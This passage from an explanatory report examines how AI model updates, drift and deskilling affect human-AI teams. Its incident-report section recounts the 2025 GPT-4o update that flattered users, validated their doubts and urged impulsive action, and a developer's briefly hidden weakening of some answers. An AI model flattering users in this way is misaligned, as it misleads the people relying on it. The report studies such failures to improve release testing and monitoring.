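These agents learned and the pupils with GPT Base did not, probably because the agents remained responsible for each conversation and saw how customers responded to the recommended wording. They could reuse a good reply when a similar problem came up. Doctors can learn less from a mark on a colonoscopy screen, because it shows where a polyp is in this patient but not how to search the next one.

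The outages do not show how long the learning lasts. An agent who loses the assistant for an afternoon may still remember replies from that morning, and she may do worse after six months without it. The result is also an average and mainly concerns speed, so it could hide a loss among the most skilled agents, who had the least to learn from the assistant and whose quality had already slipped while they used it.

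### Getting used to alerts and recommendations

A user's reliance can also change through habituation, for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy. She may stop reacting to an alert because she has seen so many, which leads her to ignore more correct alerts as well as more false ones. She may also stop checking recommendations because checking rarely turns up a mistake, and so accept more wrong ones.

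In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of alert fatigue in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. They compared each doctor's first three examinations of the day with later ones.

| | First three examinations | Later examinations |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

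The AI's advantage of about ten points had disappeared by the fourth examination. General tiredness would also have lowered detection without AI, but that rate did not fall, so Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors responded less to the alerts as the day went on. However, their conference abstract reports no direct measure of those responses, and the detection rate without AI in later examinations is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 32.9% to 49.5%. The decline also starts again each morning, so it is not a lasting change in habit.

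Interviews give some idea of what happens over longer periods. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used detection software. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors had learned over a long time to ignore false alerts and judge for themselves when the system deserved attention. Most late-career doctors had stopped using the software because the alerts distracted them and seldom pointed to anything important. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, although most last only a moment.

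The study covers only a few doctors, each interviewed once, so it cannot show that an individual moves from one pattern to the next over a career. The older doctors may have been sceptical from the start.

Several doctors who had given up on the software tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, which made them less likely to miss a better version. A doctor who keeps the software on but has learned to dismiss certain alerts has no such routine, and may keep dismissing them after an update makes them reliable. Even when participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues saw the right answer after every question, they revised their beliefs about an AI only half as much as they should have.

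There is less data on whether users check AI output less often over time. The customer-support agents followed the assistant's recommendations more closely the longer they used it, and those who followed it most closely gained most. Rising reliance was probably an improvement for many of them, but it may have been a bad habit among the most skilled, whose quality fell. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the adherence rate alone, because it includes both good and bad recommendations.

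### Why lost skill can go unnoticed

If a user always follows the AI on some kind of case, r is 1 and (1 − r) × h is zero, so her own accuracy on those cases has no effect on the team's results. She also no longer practises those cases, so she is most likely to lose skill on them.

In the example from the beginning of the report, the user follows the AI on the 80% of cases that are routine, where it is right 95% of the time, and decides the rest herself with 85% accuracy. Suppose her unaided accuracy on routine cases falls from 85% to 75% because she never works on them alone.

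| Situation | Team if she kept her skill | Team if she lost it on routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI works as before | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AI starts to fail on a quarter of routine cases, and she takes these over | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| AI is unavailable | 0.85 | 0.77 |

While the AI works, the two columns are identical, so no measure of the team's results can reveal the loss. It appears partly when an update or a shift in the cases forces her to take over some of the routine work, and fully when an outage or the product's withdrawal leaves her with all of it.

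Detection software also hides a loss of skill, because it adds its findings to the doctor's own. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of polyps herself and the AI leads her to 90% of the rest. Together they find 98%. If her own share drops to 70%, they still find 97%. The Polish figures do not fit this pattern well because detection was lower with the AI on too, which is another reason to suspect that something besides deskilling was involved.

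Good results with AI can make a loss of skill harder to see. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care may have contributed, but even if AI caused the whole reduction, the result would not show how well the same doctors would do without it. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* raises the same concern about trainees, whose lack of skill might remain hidden until they work without AI.

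Randomised trials can also mislead here. In Poland, a trial comparing examinations with and without AI during the same months would have found adenoma detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, which looks like a benefit. But both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors in earlier trials had already lost some skill, those trials overstated how much AI helps.

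Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the AI off, which would also keep doctors in practice. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the unaided detection rate from 30% to 25%, a hospital would need about 1,250 unaided examinations before introducing the AI and as many afterward. For a single doctor with 100 examinations, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A hospital that pooled its doctors' results could find out that unaided detection had fallen on average, but not which doctors had lost skill.

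## Incident reports on AI products that changed in use

When a change to an AI product goes wrong, the developer sometimes publishes an incident report. These reports cover people who were using the product for their own work when it changed, which few experiments do. They are the best source on causes, because only the developer knows everything it changed. But they rarely include measurements of how well users did their work before and after the change. Users' complaints show that the change disrupted them, but don't establish that the product became less accurate.

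The product that a user thinks of as "the model" combines a trained model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer sends with every conversation), a setting for how long the model reasons, software that controls how much of the conversation the model receives, and filters that block or redirect requests. Users learn the error boundary of this whole combination, and the developer can change any part without changing the product's name.

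### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement, and its release notes gave too little detail.

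The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter explanation, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

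OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results on fixed sets of test questions were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, users seemed to like the update. None of the tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

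Approval is a particularly poor measure here, because a flattering model can please people by no longer correcting them. Suppose a user is right on 85% of two-answer questions and an AI is right on 90%, with independent errors. They agree on 78% of questions. If the user accepts corrections at the average rates Berger and colleagues found, the team is right 88% of the time. If the AI instead always endorses the user's answer, they agree on every question and the team's accuracy falls to 85%. Yet Lu and Yin's experiments suggest that a user who gets no feedback would trust the AI that always agrees more than the one that corrects them.

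The example is extreme, and neither of OpenAI's reports measures whether people made worse decisions. The evidence from users consists of complaints, such as those reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users saw three changes in six days, all under the name GPT-4o. A user who had learned by Saturday to discount the model's praise had reason to stop doing so by Wednesday.

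Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. This time the model's name changed too, so users could tell why the answers were different. They still objected, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

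OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model. In effect, they wanted to keep the old model while they learned to use the new one. Others preferred GPT-4o, and The Decoder notes that some had grown attached to its people-pleasing style. These reactions do not show that GPT-5 gave worse answers. Someone whose prompts have stopped working may make the same complaint as someone who misses a friendly tone, but only the first person's loss affects the quality of their work.

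On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI let business and education customers keep using the model until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers who used the model through the API saw no change at the time. When people had to relearn the system therefore depended on how they accessed it.

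OpenAI justified the retirement by low usage, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates how much the model mattered to the people who had it. The company had restored it only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% refers to all users, the share among subscribers must have been higher. The figure also doesn't show how much of their work subscribers had built around the model.

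OpenAI retired the original GPT-5 for most users on the same day, about six months after its launch. A subscriber who had moved to it from GPT-4o in August therefore had to move again. Whether six months is long enough for an update to break even depends on how much she uses the product. In the earlier hypothetical example, an update broke even after 1,000 cases, which would take her less than five months at ten cases per working day but about two years at two per day.

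### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Length | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
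| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 – 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product and later added startup notices and a selector that made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the higher default after customers said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

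Anthropic introduced the bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored data from the previous request.

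A user could in principle have learned this error boundary, since the rule was just to start a new session after a long break. But few people would connect the model's forgetfulness with a lunch break an hour earlier, so the errors would have looked random to most users.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

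### Why the three changes looked like one decline

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the changes as overlapping, with symptoms that varied by when people used the tool and which features they relied on. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. None was in effect between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the fix. Someone affected by all three would have seen two declines, a recovery and another decline.

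Few users could have seen this pattern clearly, because the length instruction arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users who switched to the new model that day could easily have blamed it for problems that the instruction caused, and those who stayed on Opus 4.6 got the instruction too, although the model's name had not changed. Programmers who used Opus 4.6 through the API had none of these problems.

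Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff nor its tests reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Once Anthropic was looking for the bug, it took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

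Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty a year earlier. Infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, and the first complaints again looked like normal variation.

Anthropic's communication added to the disruption in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Its executives then attributed the problems to changes in speed and token use that the company had listed in a public changelog. The company gave its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions, and one engineer said the experience had made people question the quality of their own work, which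 is reasonable when users cannot tell whether they or the tool has changed.

### How much worse the code became

The only measured loss in Anthropic's account is the 3% drop on one test. Some users reported much larger losses. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Both figures could be accurate, since the 3% reflects only the length instruction and TrustedSec may have run into the other two problems. But the 47% may also partly reflect changes in what the firm's programmers asked for.

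Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign that quality had suffered. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The tests compared different models, and the rates differed by at most two percentage points, so they are weak evidence of a decline in March and April.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made the tool worse to save scarce computing power. The company acknowledges that demand had stretched its infrastructure but says it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic intended all three changes to reduce delays or the amount of text the model processed or wrote, which is consistent with either explanation, but the bug made requests use more computing power.

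Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. It said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers, that it would test every system prompt change on each model separately, and that it would use a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less capable for some requests and chose not to tell the users who made them. In the cases described above, the developer did not intend the harm.

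Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that classifiers (separate AI systems that check for misuse) would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities into another model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer these requests, and users would see a notice each time. The announcement did not mention another safeguard, which covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models.

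That safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how readers found it within hours, and how researchers and developers protested. They were reacting to the document, so their protests do not show that any of them had received a weakened answer.

Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguard would weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests by methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal processing or adding a small set of trained weights. The software developer Simon Willison quoted this passage before Anthropic replaced it (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguard modified the model's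 capabilities while it was running. Fortune (2026) describes the safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but this contradicts the original wording, which said that Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. Fable 5 did pass other requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had said that it would tell users about those.

Users can adapt more easily to a visible switch between models than to hidden weakening of the model they are using. If a user gets a poor answer about training infrastructure, she cannot tell whether the question was difficult or the safeguard weakened the answer. Participants in the experiment by Mohanty and colleagues did no better than chance at noticing unannounced switches between two models. If she knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, she can at least apply what she has learned about that model.

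Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. In a follow-up post, Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic warned that the visible replacement might flag more harmless requests, because a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly. The hidden version lasted three days at most, because Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 on 12 June for an unrelated reason.

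### One name, several products

Fable 5 kept changing after that, as announcements including Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) record:

| Date in 2026 | What changed for users of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Release, with hidden weakening of answers about advanced AI development |
| 10 June | Anthropic announces a visible switch to Opus 4.8 for those requests |
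| 12 June | Access ends for everyone after a US export-control order |
| 1 July | Access returns, with a new security classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | A new biology classifier reduces switches on biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests |

By August, the model that took over flagged biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A doctor who had learned in July that Fable 5 passed her questions on to another model would have found in August that Fable 5, still under the same name, answered many of them itself.

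The product also differed between users at any one time. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. According to the system card, a switch occurred in 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and command-line tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on those tasks and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Users whose work resembles these tasks were using a mixture of two models much more often than users overall.

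### Why developers' tests missed what users noticed

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not measure the behaviour that went wrong. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code measured code quality, but they missed the bug because it appeared only in resumed sessions, and the first tests of the length instruction were too narrow to show that it lowered quality.

A problem that affects few sessions can be very hard to detect from an average. Suppose that a coding tool succeeds in 80% of sessions, and that a bug lowers this to 60% in the 5% of sessions that a user resumes after a break. The overall success rate falls by one percentage point, to 79%. The developer would need about 25,600 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If it compared only resumed sessions, it would need about 80 with each version. But it has no reason to make that comparison until somebody suspects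 that the break matters.

A programmer who resumes her session after lunch every day encounters the bug every afternoon. Her sessions trigger it more often than most users' sessions do, so she may notice it long before the developer does, but her experience is a poor guide to how common it is. A colleague who starts a new session for each task could truthfully report no change.

User feedback does not always solve the problem. In the Claude Code case, complaints about three different faults arrived together with the usual complaints about difficult tasks. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI released the update partly because users in the A/B test approved of it. A specific example that the developer can reproduce is more useful than a general complaint or a rating.

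### What incident reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often updates harm users, because developers usually publish a post-mortem only if enough people object and they decide to explain what happened. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, but its report explains the failure of only one release. The cases also don't allow a fair comparison between companies, because a developer that publishes detailed accounts of its mistakes will seem less reliable than one that publishes none.

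Some harmful changes are also missing from incident reports. People quickly notice when a model flatters them, forgets things or disappears. They are much less likely to notice when it starts making plausible errors on a kind of case where they always follow it, as happened with elderly patients in the readmission example. Such an update might cause more harm than any described here without ever leading to a complaint.

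## Version control, staged release and monitoring

Never updating a model spares users the disruption of a new version, but the cases it handles can drift away from its training data. Constant updates keep the model current but leave users no fixed error boundary to learn. Developers therefore have to decide how often to update a model, how to introduce each update, and how to tell when the next one is due.

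### Frozen, occasional and continuous updating

Hatherley distinguishes three ways of keeping a model current. In conventional updating, the developer makes infrequent updates to fix problems found by users or in occasional audits. In dynamic updating, the developer monitors the model constantly but still releases separate updates. In continuous updating, new data keep flowing back into the model. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the model.

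Freezing a model makes most sense when cases barely change and users seldom learn the right answers, which would make relearning slow. It protects users' mental model but does not stop drift, as EuroSCORE's increasingly inflated predictions show. Occasional updates suit work that changes slowly enough for users to learn each version. Continuous updating best suits tasks like card-fraud filtering, where fraudsters change their methods quickly and staff investigate whatever the filter flags, so staff gain little from knowing its error boundary.

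A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that relearning costs the team K correct decisions after every update, that drift lowers team accuracy by s per case, and that each update fully reverses the drift. With N cases between updates,

**average loss per case = K/N + s × N/2,**

which is smallest when N = √(2K/s). In the earlier hypothetical example, relearning cost 8 correct decisions over 200 cases. With K = 8, the results are:

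| Loss from drift | Best interval between updates | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per 10,000 cases | 4,000 cases | 0.4 points |
| 1 point per 1,000 cases | about 1,260 cases | 1.3 points |
| 1 point per 100 cases | 400 cases | 4 points |

At ten cases per working day, 1,260 cases take about six months. If users need almost no relearning after an update, the best interval shrinks towards zero, which favours continuous updating. If drift is negligible, the interval becomes very long, which favours freezing the model. In the last row, users spend half their time relearning, so neither approach works well.

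An update may not fully reverse the drift. Hatherley cites findings that more training data can lower accuracy, and that even changing the order of the data can produce a substantially different model.

### What a version has to include

Version pinning means continuing to use a fixed version while newer ones are released. It protects users only if the version covers everything that shapes the answers:

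- the exact model, not an alias such as "latest"
- the system prompt and any standard prompts
- settings such as reasoning effort
- the tools that the model can use
- the documents it retrieves from, and the retriever that finds them

Changes to an AI agent's tools are easy to overlook. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity programming agent. The old version edited a file by rewriting all of it, whereas the new one replaces a range of lines. A programmer who used to check the whole file for accidental changes now has more reason to check that the edit is in the right place. Google scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days after the new one's release.

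Customers have to keep some of these records themselves. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for the prompts it stores for customers, and told them to move the text into their own application code. If they store each prompt there with the model's name, they can test and release the prompt and model together. Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

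A customer cannot pin the provider's filters, hardware or internal routing. Running the same small set of requests every day can reveal changes to them, even if the version name stays the same.

### A release decision

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. For a human-AI team, the most important cases to test are those in which users follow the AI. Developers can find these cases in records of the answers users accepted.

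Suppose a developer has 2,000 past cases with known answers. Users follow the AI on 1,600 of them and decide the other 400 themselves, with 85% accuracy. The developer sets two conditions for release:

1. Overall accuracy must be at least one percentage point above the old model's.
2. The developer must be 95% confident that negative flips make up less than 1% of the cases in which users follow the AI.

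| | Old model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right where users follow the AI (1,600) | 1,520 | 1,440 | 1,528 |
| Right where users decide themselves (400) | 240 | 380 | 272 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| Negative flips where users follow the AI | – | 96 (6%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Upper limit, with 95% confidence | – | about 7% | 0.9% |
| Team accuracy, habits unchanged | 93% | 89% | 93.4% |
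| Team accuracy after relearning | – | 91% | 93.4% |

Candidate B meets both conditions. Candidate A is more accurate, but it fails the second condition and would leave the team worse off even after relearning.

The upper limit matters because a small test can miss flips. If the developer had tested only 400 trusted cases and found two flips, the rate would again be 0.5%, but the upper limit would be 1.6% and candidate B would fail. Even with no flips, the developer would need about 300 trusted cases to meet the condition. The 1% limit also treats every flip alike, so the developer might add a list of serious cases on which it will accept no flips.

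A strict limit on negative flips may block every update. Merely retraining the image classifier that Yan and colleagues tested would cause negative flips on about 5% of images, so its developer would have to use compatibility training or accept a looser limit.

### Silent running, small groups and waiting

Candidate B next runs silently on live cases, while users still see only the old model's answers. Experts need to check only the cases where the two models' answers differ, because a flip cannot occur anywhere else. If the models differ on 4% of 10,000 cases, experts check 400. But silent running cannot show how users will react to the new model.

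The developer then releases candidate B to a small group and compares their decisions with everyone else's. It should assign the new version by user, not by case, since a person who gets answers from both versions must learn two error boundaries at once. A small group may also make too few decisions for the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in team accuracy from 93% to 91%, the developer needs about 2,900 decisions with known answers from each group, and more if users differ a lot. Approval ratings are quicker to collect, but a flawed update can do well on them, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did.

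After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised "soak periods" for riskier changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A soak period is a wait before the release goes further, during which problems can come to light. Two things determine how long it should be:

- **Rare faults.** A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 cases. Twenty users with ten cases a day each would need 15 working days.
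- **Relearning.** If users need 200 cases to relearn the model, that takes 20 working days. A developer who measures team performance before then may reject a good update because of a temporary dip.

### Rollback and overlap

If the small group does badly with the new version, the developer can restore the old one. This works best early on, because users who have already adapted to the new version have to change their habits again. Rolling back also does not help if the cases have changed and the old version can no longer handle them.

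If the release succeeds, the old version should stay available for a while so that users can switch when their work allows. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. These tests don't measure how people use the answers. A customer with enough staff could also measure this while both versions are available. During a 60-day overlap, a person who handles ten cases per working day makes about 430 decisions, so it would take at least 14 people to make the 5,800 decisions needed for the comparison above.

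### How long providers keep old versions

At the end of 2026, the three largest American providers offered different terms to customers who use their models through an API:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice, general models | 6 months | 60 days | No fixed minimum |
| Minimum notice, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | None stated | 2 weeks |
| Recent retirement | GPT-5: notice 11 June, shutdown 11 December 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: replaced on 8 October 2026 |
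| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

OpenAI also gives at least three months' notice before retiring specialised variants, such as those for programming, but may give less for safety or legal reasons. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API only three months ahead, although both appear to be general models. In some cases, customers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

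Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In 2025 it gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3, but it gave only 60 to 62 days for the six models whose retirement it announced in 2026. It also gives each active model a date before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. These terms cover only the platforms Anthropic operates, and the same model can have a different retirement date on others, such as Amazon Bedrock.

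Google recommends that most products use a specific stable model. It says stable models "usually don't change", whereas the "latest" alias switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. But in October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also now sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Its changelog contains no earlier warning of either change. Customers who had pinned a stable model, as Google recommends, therefore got a different one under the old name. This can matter because Yu and colleagues found negative flips between 3.7 and 3.8.

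If a provider redirects requests for a retired model to another model, the product keeps running, so users may not learn that the error boundary has moved. A failed request is inconvenient, but it alerts the customer that the model is no longer available.

Providers can also postpone retirement dates. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in September Google said it would keep the 2.5 models running until further notice for customers already using them. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, normally blocks new access one month before retirement. In September 2026 it postponed the retirement of one image model by more than five months, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

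### Why pinning only postpones the change

Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. GPT-5 will have been available in OpenAI's API for 16 months when it is retired. A customer who pins a model like these can choose when to switch within that time but must eventually do so.

Postponing updates is still useful, because a team that skips versions has fewer changes to adapt to. But each change may be larger. For example, OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and a prompt written for GPT-5 may need more work than it would after a smaller update. Until it updates, the team also goes without the improvements in the versions it skips.

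An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Nobody can force an update on its staff, but drift will continue, and the organisation has to maintain the system itself.

Researchers also lose access to retired models for comparative studies, as Anthropic acknowledges, although it keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again. An experiment that gives some people the old version and others the new one therefore has to finish before the old version is retired.

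### Detecting a shift from the inputs

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because checking them doesn't require knowing the right answers. A standard method, black-box shift detection, compares the model's output scores on recent cases with its scores on earlier ones. In tests with altered images, it needed about 200 cases to detect a shift reliably.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a method called the Detectron that can work with as few as ten. It rests on the idea that training data determine a model's answers on familiar cases but leave them open on unfamiliar ones. A second model trained on the same data should then find it easy to contradict the first only where the cases are unfamiliar. With ten new patients, the method works as follows:

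1. Train a second model to give the right answers on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the ten new patients.
2. Train further models to contradict it on any patients where the earlier ones did not. Count the patients on whom at least one model succeeded.
3. Do the same with sets of ten patients from the original population whom the deployed model did not see in training.
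4. Signal a shift if the count for the new patients is unusually high by comparison.

The second model minimises

**loss on the training data + λ × loss for agreeing on the new cases,**

with λ = 1/(m + 1) for m new cases. With ten patients, λ is 1/11. If each right answer on the training data counts as 1, contradicting the deployed model on all ten patients is worth only 10/11. The weight is therefore small enough that the second model should not sacrifice even one right answer to do so.

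If the new models contradict the deployed one on nine of the ten patients, while only one in 100 comparison sets reaches nine, that result would be very unlikely without a shift. If the patients have changed in a way the deployed model can handle, the new models should contradict it on fewer of them, so there should be no alarm. This is an advantage over methods that react to any change in the inputs.

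Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on image and tabular data and reported that it outperformed existing methods, especially when there were few cases. But it cannot detect concept drift. It also requires the training data and the ability to train new models, so a company that uses a language model through an API cannot apply it to that model. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly, will produce two or three false alarms a year.

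After an alarm, telling users to rely less on the AI helps only if they are better than it on the new cases.

### Monitoring accuracy and the team

To measure the model's accuracy, someone has to determine the correct answers for a random sample of cases. Checking only the cases that users complain about would miss the errors they accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the developer needs about 690 checked cases from before the fall and another 690 from after it.

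To monitor the team, an organisation can track how often users override the AI, how many of its errors they accept, and how well they perform without it. The next table applies these measures to the team from the beginning of the report, in which the user follows the AI on routine cases and overrides it on unusual ones. The table counts any case the user decides herself as an override.

| Situation | Override rate | AI errors accepted (share of all cases) | Team accuracy | Unaided test |
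|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 4% | 93% | 85% |
| Update, habits unchanged | 20% | 8% | 89% | 85% |
| Update, after relearning | 0% | 9% | 91% | 85% |
| Unusual cases double, added ones pass as routine | 20% | 11% | 86% | 85% |
| User loses skill on routine cases | 20% | 4% | 93% | 77% |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record it automatically. However, it stays at 20% in four of the five rows and falls to zero only when the user has relearned the model. The new model is better than the user on unusual cases, so an organisation would be wrong to take this fall as a sign of carelessness.

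Accepted errors show the harm from the update and from the change in cases, but they also rise slightly after relearning, when the team is doing better, so they are useful only alongside the team's accuracy. Only the unaided test detects the loss of skill. It has to include routine cases, which the user no longer handles alone, because the user would still score 85% on the unusual ones.

### Which practices researchers have tested

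Much of this advice comes from software engineering, where a bad release often causes crashes or failed requests that engineers can count within minutes. If a model update leads users to make worse decisions, the effect can take months to appear. It is hard to find controlled experiments that compare teams that received updates in stages with teams that received them all at once, or that test how long a waiting period should be.

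The evidence is better for individual parts. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues supports limiting new errors where users follow the AI, but doesn't establish what the limit should be. Researchers have tested compatibility training and shift detection on datasets, but mostly without users. The colonoscopy studies show that hospitals can measure unaided performance, but not whether measuring it prevents a loss of skill. Rollback restores the old model, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly users recover.

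### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which discourages frequent updates. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

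According to the FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

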